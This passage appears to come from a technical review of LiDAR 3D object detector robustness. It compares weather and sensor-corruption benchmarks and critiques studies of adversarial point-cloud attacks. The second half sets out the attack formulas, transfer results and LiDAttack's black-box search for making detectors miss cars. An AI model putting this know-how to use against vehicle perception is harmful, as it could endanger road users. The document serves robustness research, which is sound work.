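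Li and colleagues simulated rain and snow with LISA (LiDAR light scattering augmentation), another simulator that weakens echoes and adds false ones. Their example of simulated rain has sparse false points around the sensor and gaps in the road surface, much like a real rainy scan from the same place.

On KITTI-C, snow lowers SECOND's car detection score from 81.59 to 52.34, and rain lowers it to 52.55. In Li and colleagues' tests, the eight detectors' car detection scores fell by an average of 26.5 points in rain and 45.6 in snow. But PointPillars, which loses more than half its car detection score in KITTI-C's snow, loses almost nothing in nuScenes-C's snow.

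### Why snow hurts PointPillars on one benchmark only

Dong and colleagues suggest that nuScenes detectors cope with bad weather because their training data contain some, such as rain. KITTI's training data do not. PointPillars' scores on the other classes and on Waymo-C help to test this:

| PointPillars on | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI-C, cars | 78.41 | 36.47 | 36.18 | 64.28 |
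| KITTI-C, pedestrians | 51.41 | 49.07 | 49.23 | 0.05 |
| KITTI-C, cyclists | 62.81 | 44.15 | 44.65 | 2.77 |
| Waymo-C | 59.13 | 33.39 | 34.85 | 0.92 |
| nuScenes-C, ten classes | 27.69 | 27.57 | 27.71 | 24.49 |

In these results, whether a detector saw a type of weather in training does not consistently predict how well it handles that weather. The KITTI detector never saw snow in training, yet it loses less than 5% of its pedestrian score in snow. PointPillars loses 41% of its Waymo-C score in simulated rain, although Waymo's recordings include some rain. Dong and colleagues trained it on part of the data, however, and it is unclear how much rain that part contained. Li and colleagues list rain, but not snow or fog, among the conditions in nuScenes. On nuScenes-C, CenterPoint loses more in fog (26%) than in rain (5%), as its training would predict, but it loses only 6% in snow.

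The matching rule probably explains part of the difference, since KITTI's rule rejects small sideways shifts that the nuScenes rule mostly accepts. Li and colleagues found that, among correctly classified boxes that overlapped a car, the share with too little overlap to count as a match was 18% on clean data, 29% in rain and 36% in snow. A more lenient rule would accept many of these boxes. The matching rule would not explain the pedestrian scores, though, because KITTI also uses overlap to match pedestrians, and a small shift matters more for a small box.

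The sensors and their data also differ. KITTI's LiDAR has 64 beams and its detectors usually work on a single sweep, while the nuScenes LiDAR has 32 beams and its detectors usually merge ten sweeps. Dong and colleagues' example code for nuScenes applies the corruption after this merging, so a car has many more points to lose before it becomes hard to recognise. Their code also has a separate snow function for nuScenes, but that cannot be the main reason for the contrast between the benchmarks, since rain shows the same contrast and both benchmarks use the same rain simulator.

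Li and colleagues found a better explanation in KITTI's intensity values. On cars, 58.94% of the points have a recorded intensity of zero, compared with 10.01% on pedestrians, and LISA's simulated rain and snow easily block such points. The sensor measured a distance to these points, so it must have received an echo from them, and a zero probably means that the echo was too weak to register on the intensity scale. A simulator that treats zero as no returned light will delete more than half of the points on cars in even light rain.

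If that is what happens, heavier rain should do little further damage. Li and colleagues raised the rainfall from 5 to 500 mm per hour, and the average loss for cars stayed between 25.4 and 27.1 points at all five levels. KITTI-C's heaviest rain is only about 7 mm per hour, yet SECOND loses 25 points there on the same average. The loss in snow starts at almost the same level, 26.9 points, but rises to 67.5 as the snowfall increases a hundredfold. KITTI-C uses only the lower part of that range, which would explain why its snow and rain scores are nearly identical.

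The halving of PointPillars' car score is therefore probably mostly an artefact of how LISA handles KITTI's intensity values. The comparison also uses only cars, the worst-hit class in KITTI, while the nuScenes score averages ten classes. Averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists, PointPillars loses 33% in KITTI-C's snow, compared with 53% for cars alone. The remaining difference between the datasets may come from the matching rule, the merged sweeps and the training data, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Counting the zero-intensity points on nuScenes cars and scoring the KITTI-C boxes by centre distance would separate most of these causes.

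Intensity may have the opposite effect in fog. Hahner and colleagues' method estimates the fog's echo from the intensity the sensor recorded in clear air. A point with zero intensity gets no fog echo and stays where it is, which would leave many points on cars in place while those on pedestrians moved. Pedestrian detection did decline more than car detection in both sets of fog tests, but the effect of intensity does not explain why the size of the decline differs so much between the two sets.

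### Simulated weather and real weather

To check their simulated weather, Dong and colleagues split the nuScenes validation data by its real conditions. The LiDAR-only detectors scored as follows:

| Detector | Clean → simulated rain | Real sun → real rain | Real day → real night |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 27.69 → 27.71 | 27.60 → 27.12 | 27.41 → 18.74 |
| SSN | 46.65 → 46.50 | 47.01 → 44.23 | 46.70 → 24.48 |
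| CenterPoint | 59.28 → 56.08 | 56.00 → 54.20 | 56.69 → 30.98 |

The simulation correctly predicts that rain reduces these detectors' performance only slightly, but not which detector it affects most. In simulated rain, CenterPoint loses the largest share of its performance, at 5.4%, while SSN, a voxel-based detector that also uses object shape, loses only 0.3%. In real rain, SSN loses the most, at 5.9%, and CenterPoint loses 3.2%.

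The night scores show that such comparisons can mislead. LiDAR emits its own light, so darkness should hardly affect it, yet CenterPoint's score falls by 45% at night. The night recordings must differ in other ways, such as where the car drove and which kinds of objects were present. The rainy recordings may also differ in these ways, which could account for a change of two or three points. The check also doesn't cover simulated fog or snow, or the much larger rain losses on KITTI-C.

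Li and colleagues took another approach to snow and fog, testing whether neural networks trained on real scans could classify simulated ones. They trained one network to tell real snowy scans from clear ones using Boreas, a dataset recorded over several seasons, then ran it on KITTI scans, some clean and some with simulated snow. It classified 97.13% of these correctly, compared with 99.11% of real scans it had not trained on. A second network, trained on real fog, was 92.60% accurate on simulated fog but only 80.00% on real fog.

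These figures are weaker support than they appear. They show that simulated snow looks more like real snow than like clear weather, which could also be true of a crude simulation. The fog network did better on simulated fog than on real fog, so the simulated fog may be more obvious, although Li and colleagues attribute the lower score on real fog to the small dataset. Neither test measures whether a detector misses the same cars in simulated and real weather.

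Li and colleagues found that rain changed LiDAR scans too subtly for their classifiers to pick up, so they compared real and simulated scans by eye. But the detectors lost 26 points of AP in the same simulated rain. Both findings can be true if the loss comes from points disappearing from cars, which make up a small part of the scan. Even so, such a large loss is hard to reconcile with rain that barely changes the scan.

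Training results provide better evidence about the simulations. Hahner and colleagues found that training with simulated fog improved detection on real foggy recordings, and the later snowfall method did the same for real snow. The simulations must therefore capture something that matters in real weather, although they can still misestimate how much performance detectors lose in it.

Newer work still uses simulated weather. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* reports KITTI-C scores for cars, the class that simulated rain and snow hurt most. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) also evaluates a fusion detector on KITTI-C's rain, fog and sunlight, but adds DENSE, a dataset of real fog from northern Europe with visibility between 20 and 100 m. Three of KITTI-C's five fog levels have visibility above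 100 m. Testing on both real and simulated data is the right way to check a simulation, provided researchers run the same detector on both and compare the losses at equal visibility.

### Missing points

Sensor faults are easier to simulate than weather because most of them only involve deleting or moving points. Random deletion does little harm, since a car reduced from 200 points to 140 still looks like a car. When Li and colleagues removed up to a third of all points at random, the detectors' AP for cars fell by 2.2 percentage points. On KITTI-C, which removes up to 30% of the points, SECOND's AP drops only from 81.59 to 80.18.

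Losing whole beams is somewhat worse than losing points at random, because it leaves horizontal gaps. When Li and colleagues deleted 19 of the scan's beams, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. Clustered losses are worse still. In another test, they picked centres throughout the scan and deleted three quarters of the LiDAR points around each one. The mildest setting removes at most a quarter of the scan, less than the random deletion above, but lowers accuracy by 5.2 points. The strongest setting lowers it by 35.8. The location of the missing LiDAR points matters more than their number, since one gap can remove most of a car.

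Li and colleagues found that the share of correct boxes stayed fairly steady for objects up to about 30 m away and fell beyond that, on both clean and corrupted data.

A lost field of view is the extreme case of clustered loss. Dirt or an object fixed to the car blocks the laser over a wide angle, removing all points in that direction. On nuScenes-C, this lowers CenterPoint's score from 59.28 to 20.84. The five severities leave the LiDAR with a view of 210, 180, 150, 120 and 90 degrees, which averages 42% of the full circle. If objects were spread evenly around the car, a detector that worked as well as before within the remaining view would keep about the same percentage of its score. CenterPoint keeps 35%, SSN 33% and PointPillars 32%.

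Most of the loss thus comes from objects blocked from the sensor's view, which the benchmark still counts as misses. No change to a LiDAR-only detector would let it find most of these objects in a single scan. The useful response would be for the car to detect the blockage and slow down, but mAP does not measure this.

### Stray points

Interference, or crosstalk, occurs when a LiDAR detects a pulse from another LiDAR nearby and records it as its own echo. Because the pulse's timing is wrong, the point appears at the wrong distance. Dong and colleagues simulate crosstalk by moving between 0.4% and 2% of the points by random amounts of around 3 m. For strong sunlight, which raises the noise in the receiver, they move 1% to 5% of the points by around 2 m. For ordinary range noise, they move every point by a few centimetres.

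Detectors differ far more under these errors than under missing points. The table shows the share of clean AP that each detector loses for cars on KITTI-C, calculated from Dong and colleagues' scores. Part-A² refines its boxes using the positions of points within an object, and 3DSSD is a fast detector that processes a subset of the points.

| Detector | Works on | Small noise on all points | Crosstalk | Sunlight | All 19 corruptions |
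|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | 20% | 2% | 4% | 13.7% |
| Part-A² | voxels | 26% | 3% | 7% | 15.2% |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | 23% | 2% | 5% | 14.0% |
| PointPillars | pillars | 5% | 10% | 21% | 16.5% |
| PointRCNN | points | 24% | 11% | 22% | 15.9% |
| 3DSSD | points | 26% | 42% | 67% | 24.3% |

Moving at most 2% of the points lowers 3DSSD's score by two fifths. This is likely because 3DSSD favours points that are far apart in position or learned features, so it tends to select stray points. In PointPillars, one stray point at any height can change the features of a whole pillar, whereas in SECOND it affects only its own small voxel and the cells around it.

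The ranking is different under small noise, where PointPillars loses the least accuracy on KITTI-C. This is perhaps because a shift of a few centimetres usually leaves a point in the same 16 cm pillar, and a vertical shift never moves it to another. On nuScenes-C, however, PointPillars loses 30% under this noise and CenterPoint 23%, so cell size alone does not predict the result.

### Are voxels sturdier than points?

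Li and colleagues concluded that voxel-based detectors are generally more robust than point-based ones. They suggested that grouping neighbouring points into a cell evens out local noise and gaps. Dong and colleagues found no clear difference between the two and noted that this contradicted the earlier result.

Li and colleagues tested six voxel-based detectors but only one purely point-based detector, PointRCNN, and the difference between the two kinds was small. PointRCNN lost an average of 11.6 points over the 24 corruptions for which they report a result. The voxel-based detectors lost an average of 10.7 over the same 24, ranging from 9.9 for CenterPoint to 12.1 for BtcDet, which estimates the hidden parts of objects. The gap between the two kinds is about one point, less than half the spread among the voxel-based detectors.

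Dong and colleagues tested two point-based detectors, PointRCNN and 3DSSD, and overstated PointRCNN's robustness. They list it among the three most robust detectors, with an RCE of 13.61%, but their own scores for it, 80.57 on clean data and 67.74 under corruption, give 15.9%. That puts it fourth of six, with 3DSSD last. The corrected figures slightly support Li and colleagues' conclusion, though two detectors are too few to represent all point-based detectors.

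Results for each type of error are more informative than the average. Detectors with small voxels do much better with stray points, and Li and colleagues' results agree. When they scattered false points through the scene, PointRCNN lost 6.5 points and the voxel-based detectors lost between 1.8 and 4.6. But when they added uniform noise to the measured distances, PointRCNN lost 8.3 points and SECOND lost 9.5, so voxels do not reliably even out small errors. VoTr, which uses a transformer on voxels, lost only about 4. A benchmark will therefore favour voxel-based detectors if it has many stray-point tests, but may not if it has many small-noise tests.

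Dong and colleagues point out that the two detectors with the highest losses, PointPillars and 3DSSD, were both designed for speed. Designing for speed may reduce robustness, but each detector also has a specific weakness to stray points. Li and colleagues found that detectors with a second stage, which refines the first boxes, lost 11.2 points, compared with 10.7 for those without. A difference of half a point between groups of five and three detectors is weak evidence. All of these detectors date from 2021 or earlier, and none of the comparisons varies a single design choice while keeping the rest of the detector the same.

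### Motion

A LiDAR sensor takes time to complete a scan, and the car carrying it can move during that time. The nuScenes sensor takes a twentieth of a second to rotate once, in which a car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 m. Ten merged sweeps cover about 6 m of travel at that speed. Motion compensation has to align all these points. If the recorded motion of the sensor's car is wrong, a parked car may appear smeared or in the wrong place, even though the laser measured every distance correctly.

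This error lowers detection scores on nuScenes-C more than any other. CenterPoint falls from 59.28 to 11.02, SSN from 46.65 to 10.39 and PointPillars from 27.69 to 3.85. Dong and colleagues conclude that motion is the most serious threat. They describe the noise they add as small, but the displacement caused by a rotation error grows with distance. They add noise of 0.02 to 0.10 to the rotation matrix, which moves a point 30 m away by about 0.6 to 3 m.

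Shifts of that size would put many boxes outside most of the nuScenes matching limits, even if the detector placed them perfectly on the displaced points. An error of 0.02 also corresponds to a rotation of more than one degree, which is probably far larger than the error of a working positioning system between sweeps. The result is good evidence that detectors depend on accurate motion data, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often inaccurate data will make them fail.

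Objects also move during the scan. To simulate this, Dong and colleagues cut each object into three parts and shift the last part by 0.2 to 0.6 m and the middle part by half as much. SECOND's AP on KITTI-C falls from 81.59 to 52.69 for cars and from 51.14 to 3.57 for pedestrians. Even the smallest shift distorts a pedestrian more than walking would in a single sweep. A KITTI sweep takes 0.1 s, in which someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 15 cm, and the laser passes over them in a small fraction of that time. The shifts are more realistic for detectors that merge sweeps. CenterPoint's score on nuScenes-C falls from 59.28 to 44.30, a smaller proportional drop than SECOND's.

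## Adversarial changes to LiDAR point clouds

In Li and colleagues' tests, randomly deleting up to a third of a scan's points lowered the detectors' AP for cars by about two points. An attacker who chooses which points to delete can do more damage with far fewer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the 2% of points that mattered most according to each detector's gradients, eight detectors lost an average of 37.5% of their mAP. This is a digital attack, which edits the point cloud after the sensor has recorded it. Digital attacks test how a detector responds to a change, whether or not anyone could produce that change on a road.

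### Moving, removing and adding points

Zhang and colleagues adapted three attacks from earlier research on point clouds, and these are still the usual set. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the same three, and Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, built them into software for testing LiDAR models. In all three, the attacker tries to raise the detection loss L, the quantity that training reduces. L is low when the predicted boxes fit the true ones.

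To move points, the attacker looks for an altered point cloud X_a that minimises

J = −L(X_a, G) + λ × D(X, X_a)

Here X is the original point cloud, G is the set of true boxes, D measures how far the points have moved, and λ sets how heavily a large change counts against the attack. The attack repeats this step:

X_a ← Clip( X_a − α × ∇J / ‖∇J‖ )

Here ∇J is the gradient of J, and α is the step size. Stepping against the gradient lowers J, which raises the loss. If a point is more than ε from its original position, Clip moves it straight back toward that position until the distance is exactly ε. For a limit of 10 cm, Zhang and colleagues used 40 steps with α set to 3.3 mm. They tried three versions: the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes a single step; MI-FGM, which takes many steps and carries part of each step's direction into the next; and projected gradient descent (PGD), which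 takes many steps from a random starting displacement.

To remove points, the attacker scores each point p by ‖∂L/∂p‖, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small shift of that point. Zhang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring points in ten rounds and recalculated the scores each time, because a point's importance depends on which others are left. To add points, they copied the highest-scoring points and then moved only the copies.

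A mistimed laser echo moves a point towards the sensor or away from it, never sideways, so a LiDAR sensor could not produce most of the point clouds created by moving points in any direction. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) stays within this limit by only removing points or shifting them along their rays. Zhang and colleagues let points move in any direction. They argue that such shifts are plausible even without an attacker, since sensor errors and the car's movement also displace points. However, ordinary errors do not all move points in the most harmful direction.

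### Why voxels obstruct gradient attacks

SECOND describes each voxel by the average position of its n points, f. The gradient for any one of these points is therefore

∂L/∂p = (1/n) × ∂L/∂f

The right-hand side is the same for every point in the voxel, so the attack pushes them all the same way. Zhang and colleagues count this as a weakness of the attack, but it has little effect while the points stay in their voxel, because the detector uses only their average. It matters at voxel borders, where pushing one point of four into an empty neighbouring voxel would make that voxel occupied. The attack cannot select one point to push, because all four share the same gradient.

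Voxel borders also make the gradient misleading, because it describes the effect of changing the average position while every point stays in its voxel. SECOND's voxels on KITTI are 5 cm wide, 5 cm long and 10 cm high, so a horizontal shift of 7 cm almost always moves a point into a different voxel. If the attacker keeps the old grouping, the occupied voxels still outline the car correctly, and SECOND keeps 98.63% of its mAP even with a limit of 10 cm. If the detector regroups the moved points, as it would in normal use, the changes no longer have the effect the gradient predicted. This explains how SECOND could look immune to the 7 cm attack, with an mAP ratio of 103.19%.

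Reversing every shift turned the same attack into a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues found this by trial and did not derive it. They then varied the voxel size, with PGD and a limit of 10 cm:

| Voxel size in SECOND | mAP ratio, original direction | mAP ratio, reversed direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 × 10 cm | 93.77% | 70.80% |
| 10 × 10 × 20 cm | 101.10% | 74.23% |
| 16 × 16 × 40 cm | 93.61% | 97.37% |
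| 20 × 20 × 40 cm | 89.55% | 101.78% |

At the two larger voxel sizes, more points stay in their voxel, and the original direction does more harm. This supports the explanation that points crossing voxel borders make the gradient unreliable. It also means that the more harmful direction depends on the detector's settings, and an attacker who must guess between two directions probably hasn't found the worst change.

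Other researchers have fixed the gradient instead. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (2021) replaces the hard border with a smooth function, so that the gradient reflects a point's approach to the next voxel. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022) extends this to the whole path from the points to the network's output. Both papers use sparse convolutions, as SECOND does. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* includes a detector whose voxels hold a distance-weighted sum of nearby points, partly because its gradients are easier to calculate. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (2021) avoids the problem by designing the attack on PointRCNN, which has no voxels, and then testing it on a pillar-based detector.

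Gkillas and colleagues write that white-box attacks establish an upper bound on the risk from attackers. SECOND is a counterexample, because an attack made with full access to the detector improved its score.

### Eight detectors under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested eight detectors on KITTI and Waymo, using the reversed direction where it worked better. The two not yet described are Voxel-RCNN, which refines its boxes using voxel features, and PDV, which also uses the density of the points in each candidate box. The table gives mAP ratios on KITTI in per cent. The first three columns are for points moved by up to 10 cm. "Segmentation" means the perturbation came from a network that classifies each point and draws no boxes. "Lowest" is the detector's lowest ratio in any of the study's tests of moved points, including those with perturbations made on other detectors.

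| Detector | Moved, own gradients | Moved, segmentation | Moved, lowest | 2% removed | 164 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.80 | 48.09 | 41.92 | 67.92 | 85.50 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 80.24 | 59.95 | 47.80 | 64.84 | 91.45 |
| PDV | 61.61 | 61.72 | 48.93 | 48.13 | 64.14 |
| Part-A² | 75.11 | 47.43 | 44.06 | 64.54 | 92.58 |
| PV-RCNN | 49.80 | 43.20 | 37.68 | 63.21 | 90.56 |
| PointPillars | 7.28 | 80.23 | 7.28 | 65.14 | 89.80 |
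| 3DSSD | 19.07 | 62.15 | 19.07 | 57.75 | 68.27 |
| PointRCNN | 14.44 | 56.88 | 14.44 | 68.49 | 72.86 |
| Average | 47.29 | 57.46 | 32.6 | 62.50 | 81.89 |

(One passage of the paper gives the PointPillars ratio as 72.82%. Its mAP fell from 67.22 to 4.89, which is 7.28%, as in the paper's tables.)

Moving points does the most damage on average, but the limits on the three attacks are not equivalent. The attack that moves points can move every point in the scan, while the one that adds points adds only 164. The 10 cm limit on movement is also large compared with the 2 cm accuracy of the nuScenes LiDAR. With a limit of 1 cm, PointPillars loses 19% of its mAP, 3DSSD 11% and PointRCNN 10%, while the other five detectors lose less than 4%.

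The results for added points probably understate the danger. In the table's tests, the copies could move up to 30 cm. Zhang and colleagues also tried limits from 5 cm to 1 m, and 3DSSD scored 45.29 mAP at 10 cm and 59.23 at 1 m. A wider limit allows everything that a narrower one does, so the detector's worst-case score cannot rise as the limit grows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the copies drift away from the places where they do harm. If so, the search is failing to find the most harmful positions, and the 81.89% average is too favourable.

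### Perturbations made on another detector

An attacker without access to the target can design a perturbation on a different detector and hope that it transfers. Point removal transfers almost completely. PDV's gradients are better than other detectors' at identifying points that every detector relies on, but PDV itself is not unusually fragile. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the points chosen with PDV's gradients, PDV's ratio was 48.13%, the lowest of any detector attacked with its own gradients. They attribute this to PDV's use of point density, but the other seven detectors did about as badly, with ratios between 43.85% and 53.14%. When they chose the points with the other detectors' gradients, PDV kept between 53.87% and 67.78%, much like the rest.

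Using the points chosen for PDV against all eight detectors lowers the average ratio from 62.50% to 49.0%. With added points, PDV's gradients lower the average from 81.89% to 70.1%. The white-box averages are therefore a poor measure of the worst case, because an attacker with no access to the target can do more harm than Zhang and colleagues' white-box attack.

Attacks that move points transfer less evenly between models. Perturbations made on PointRCNN reduced SECOND's score to 49.77%, while those made with SECOND's own gradients only reduced it to 70.80%. Perturbations made on the segmentation network, which has neither SECOND's voxels nor its detection head, lowered the score slightly further than PointRCNN's did. These results confirm that SECOND's white-box score reflected a weak attack.

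These results also weaken the case for voxel-based detectors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these detectors are still generally more robust than point-based ones, even after counting the transferred attacks, and they do keep more in the "lowest" column. But only the point-based detectors faced attacks that used their own reliable gradients. Under the segmentation network's perturbation, which was not tuned to any of the detectors, 3DSSD and PointRCNN kept an average of 59.5%, compared with 54.3% for the four voxel-based detectors. The segmentation network was a PointNet++, which PointRCNN uses as its backbone, so the test should if anything have been harder for PointRCNN.

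### The weak spot in PointPillars

PointPillars is easy to attack only with a perturbation designed for it. It has the lowest ratio under perturbations made with its own gradients and the highest under the segmentation network's perturbation. It keeps at least 80% of its mAP under perturbations made on the other seven detectors.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of PointPillars at a time. With pillars between 8 and 20 cm wide, the ratio stayed below 8% at the 10 cm limit, so pillar size was not responsible. The description of the points was. These are the ratios for the normal description, in the last row, and with parts of it left out:

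| Description of each point | 5 cm limit | 10 cm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Position and reflectance only | 83.77% | 64.25% |
| Plus offset from the average point | 49.65% | 25.24% |
| Plus offset from the pillar's centre | 36.50% | 11.59% |
| Plus both offsets | 32.86% | 7.28% |

The scale of the offsets probably explains this. A point's position along the road can be anywhere from 0 to 70 m, so 10 cm is a tiny change. Its offset from the centre of a 16 cm pillar can only be between −8 and 8 cm along each axis, so the same 10 cm is more than half of the range. A point that crosses into the next pillar also jumps from one end of that range to the other. Without the offsets, PointPillars does about as well under a white-box attack as SECOND does under a weaker attack.

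PointPillars also gives the attacker a better gradient than SECOND because its network processes each point separately before combining them, so different points in a pillar receive different gradients. The ablation does not show how much of the damage comes from these gradients and how much from the offsets.

### Newer detectors and newer attacks

Chandorkar and colleagues argued in July 2026 that these findings concerned old detectors and attacks borrowed from image research. They tested CenterPoint and PointPillars alongside two newer detectors, FocalFormer3D and PillarNeSt, with five attacks designed for LiDAR. Three of the attacks come from a method called IoU-S, which moves, removes or adds points to lower the detector's confidence, calculated as

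confidence = √(class probability × IoU score)

The fourth, the non-end-to-end attack (NE), targets the features inside the network. It suppresses those that contribute most to detection and amplifies those that contribute little. The fifth is LiDAttack, a black-box attack. The table shows the share of AP lost on nuScenes, in per cent, first for cars and then for the "safety critical" group of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists:

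| Detector | Moved | Removed | Added | NE | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (voxels) | 65.5 / 85.8 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 16.6 / 41.9 | −0.1 / 0.9 |
| FocalFormer3D (voxels) | 38.9 / 81.5 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 17.5 / 30.1 | 0.3 / 2.6 |
| PillarNeSt (pillars) | 20.2 / 38.9 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 32.2 / 54.8 | 8.0 / 19.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| PointPillars (pillars) | 10.0 / 23.9 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 85.4 / 36.5 | 8.6 / 26.1 | 0.0 / 1.0 |

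CenterPoint loses 65.5% of its car AP when an attack moves points and 3.9% when it adds them, while PointPillars loses 10.0% and 85.4%. On Waymo, moving points makes CenterPoint lose 91.0% of its car AP, FocalFormer3D 88.5%, PillarNeSt 18.6% and PointPillars 9.4%. Most errors across the attacks were missed objects rather than false detections. This was also true of FocalFormer3D under moved points, although its designers intended it to miss fewer objects.

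Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as older ones and that pillars are more robust than voxels. The table supports the first claim only loosely. Under the most damaging of the five attacks for each detector, the two newer ones lose 38.9% and 32.2% of their car AP, while the older ones lose 65.5% and 85.4%. For the safety-critical group, though, PointPillars has the smallest maximum loss. The second claim depends on which attacks are counted, because PointPillars also has the largest car loss in the table.

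The choice of attacks also partly determined the result. To be fair to every design, Chandorkar and colleagues included at least one attack that they expected to be effective against each detector. They expected added points to work against pillar-based detectors and moved points to work against voxel-based ones, and their results matched.

Added points probably harm PointPillars for the same reason that stray points from crosstalk do. PillarNeSt loses much less car AP. It uses the average of each feature as well as the maximum, which should dilute the effect of a single point, but it also has a different backbone and head, so the smaller loss can't be attributed to the averaging alone. Chandorkar and colleagues attribute the high losses for pedestrians and cyclists to the small number of pillars these objects cover. This explanation fits PillarNeSt, which loses more on these classes than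 on cars, but not PointPillars, which loses far less on them.

### Are pillars fragile to moved points?

The two studies appear to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues found that PointPillars was the detector most vulnerable to moved points, while Chandorkar and colleagues found it the least vulnerable.

Both studies used Waymo, but PointPillars lost 95% of its mAP in one and 9.4% of its car AP in the other, so the dataset doesn't explain the difference. The quality of the trained detectors probably doesn't either, since the two versions of PointPillars had similar clean scores on Waymo, 57.0 and 58.4.

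A different distance limit alone does not explain why the 2026 tests reversed the ranking of PointPillars and voxel-based detectors. A stricter limit could account for PointPillars' small loss in those tests, since it lost only 9% on KITTI and 6% on Waymo when Zhang and colleagues limited their attack to 0.5 cm. But SECOND lost less than 1% at that limit, whereas the voxel-based CenterPoint lost more than half of its car AP in the 2026 tests. A wider limit would explain CenterPoint's loss but make PointPillars' small loss harder to explain.

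The remaining difference is the attack. Zhang and colleagues' version follows the detector's gradients, which are useful in PointPillars but misleading when voxels are small. IoU-S minimises a different quantity and evidently works much better on CenterPoint. On PointPillars, it causes a 10% loss, similar to that from perturbations designed for other detectors in Zhang and colleagues' tests. This suggests that IoU-S did not find PointPillars' main weakness.

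The two results are compatible if we treat each score as an upper limit on robustness. Zhang and colleagues found small shifts that disable PointPillars, and these remain harmful even if a different attack fails to find them. CenterPoint's loss shows that SECOND's good score is not evidence that voxels protect a detector. Pillars and at least some voxel-based detectors are fragile to moved points. To learn which is more fragile, someone would have to run both attacks on both kinds of detector with the same distance limit. The software by Gkillas and colleagues would make this easier, because it runs the same attack code on any detector that can return its boxes and gradients.

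### Do denser scans help?

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that detectors are more robust on Waymo than on KITTI, and attributed this to Waymo's denser point clouds. For example, PDV's ratio when points are moved by up to 10 cm is 61.61% on KITTI and 84.37% on Waymo. Chandorkar and colleagues found that density and robustness were largely unrelated, and argued that a denser scan can even help an attacker.

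When the attack moves points, ratios calculated from the absolute scores in Zhang and colleagues' appendix are 9 to 23 percentage points higher on Waymo for PDV, PV-RCNN, Part-A² and Voxel-RCNN, and 1.5 points higher for SECOND. The other three of the eight detectors do slightly worse on Waymo, with ratios of 4.9% for PointPillars, 12.1% for PointRCNN and 16.3% for 3DSSD. The benefit appears only in detectors with small voxels, where the attack is least reliable. A denser scan may put more points in each voxel, so that more of them share a gradient, which would mean that density weakened the attack rather than made the detector more robust.

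For removed points, the average ratio is 65.5% on Waymo and 62.50% on KITTI. PV-RCNN goes against the trend, falling from 63.21% to 44.9%.

Chandorkar and colleagues' comparison also has problems. Moving points lowered the scores of CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D much more on Waymo, which has 64 laser beams, than on nuScenes, which has 32, but the pillar-based detectors' scores fell by about the same amount on both. The two datasets also use different scoring rules. Waymo's standard rule requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap, as KITTI's does, so a displaced box can fail there and still count as correct on nuScenes.

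Comparing objects within one dataset avoids this difference. Chandorkar and colleagues grouped objects by their number of points and found that most attacks succeeded less often on objects with more points. But they counted the points after the attack, so an attack that deletes points shifts the objects it damages most into the sparser groups. An attack that moves points largely avoids this bias, and its success against CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D did not depend on the number of points. It also succeeded about as often on objects within 20 m of the car as on those farther away, although near objects have many more points.

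Higher point density therefore seems to offer little protection against attacks that move points. It may help against attacks that remove them, since more points remain. A proper test would thin out the scans of a single dataset, retrain the same detector on them and repeat the attack.

### LiDAttack's conflicting results

Reported results differ most for the black-box attack. In *LiDAttack*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) report success rates of around 90% with ten added points. Chandorkar and colleagues found that no detector lost more than 2.6% of its AP on nuScenes under the same attack, and they describe the detectors as robust to black-box attacks.

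LiDAttack searches for a few points to place within 20 cm of a chosen target, such as a car. It starts with 20 random candidates, each a small set of points, and runs each one through the detector. While the detector still recognises the target, a candidate's score is

f = 1 − S

where S is the detector's confidence. The search then combines the coordinates of high-scoring candidates, changes some at random and repeats this for up to 1,000 generations. In each generation it also tries small random changes to the points and sometimes accepts a worse candidate, a technique called simulated annealing, which helps it escape dead ends. Once the attack succeeds, the score also favours points close to the target and to one another, so that a small solid object could produce them.

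Ten added points gave these success rates for cars of moderate difficulty:

| Detector | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 91% | 93% |
| PointPillars | 87% | 93% |
| PV-RCNN++ (a later version of PV-RCNN) | 73% | 85% |

The attack's success rate against PointPillars on KITTI is 71% with five adversarial points and 100% with 40. The rate drops sharply if the target turns more than about 10 degrees from the viewing angle for which the search found the points.

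Two studies attacked the same detector, PointPillars, on nuScenes, so a difference in detectors cannot explain their conflicting results. Chen and colleagues report 93%, while Chandorkar and colleagues found a loss of 0.0% for cars.

Counting objects that the detector misses anyway can inflate an attack's success rate, but only slightly here. Chen and colleagues report that PointPillars misidentified 8% of moderate targets on KITTI without an attack. If their 87% success rate includes all of these, the attack still succeeded on (0.87 − 0.08)/0.92, or 86%, of the remaining targets.

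The two studies also use different measures. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful when the confidence falls below the detector's default threshold, even if the class is right. AP uses confidence only to rank the boxes, so if every box lost confidence equally, the success rate could be high and AP unchanged. Chandorkar and colleagues measured confidence as well as AP. Under LiDAttack, PointPillars' average confidence for cars on nuScenes rose by 0.1%, so AP did not miss a general drop in confidence in their tests.

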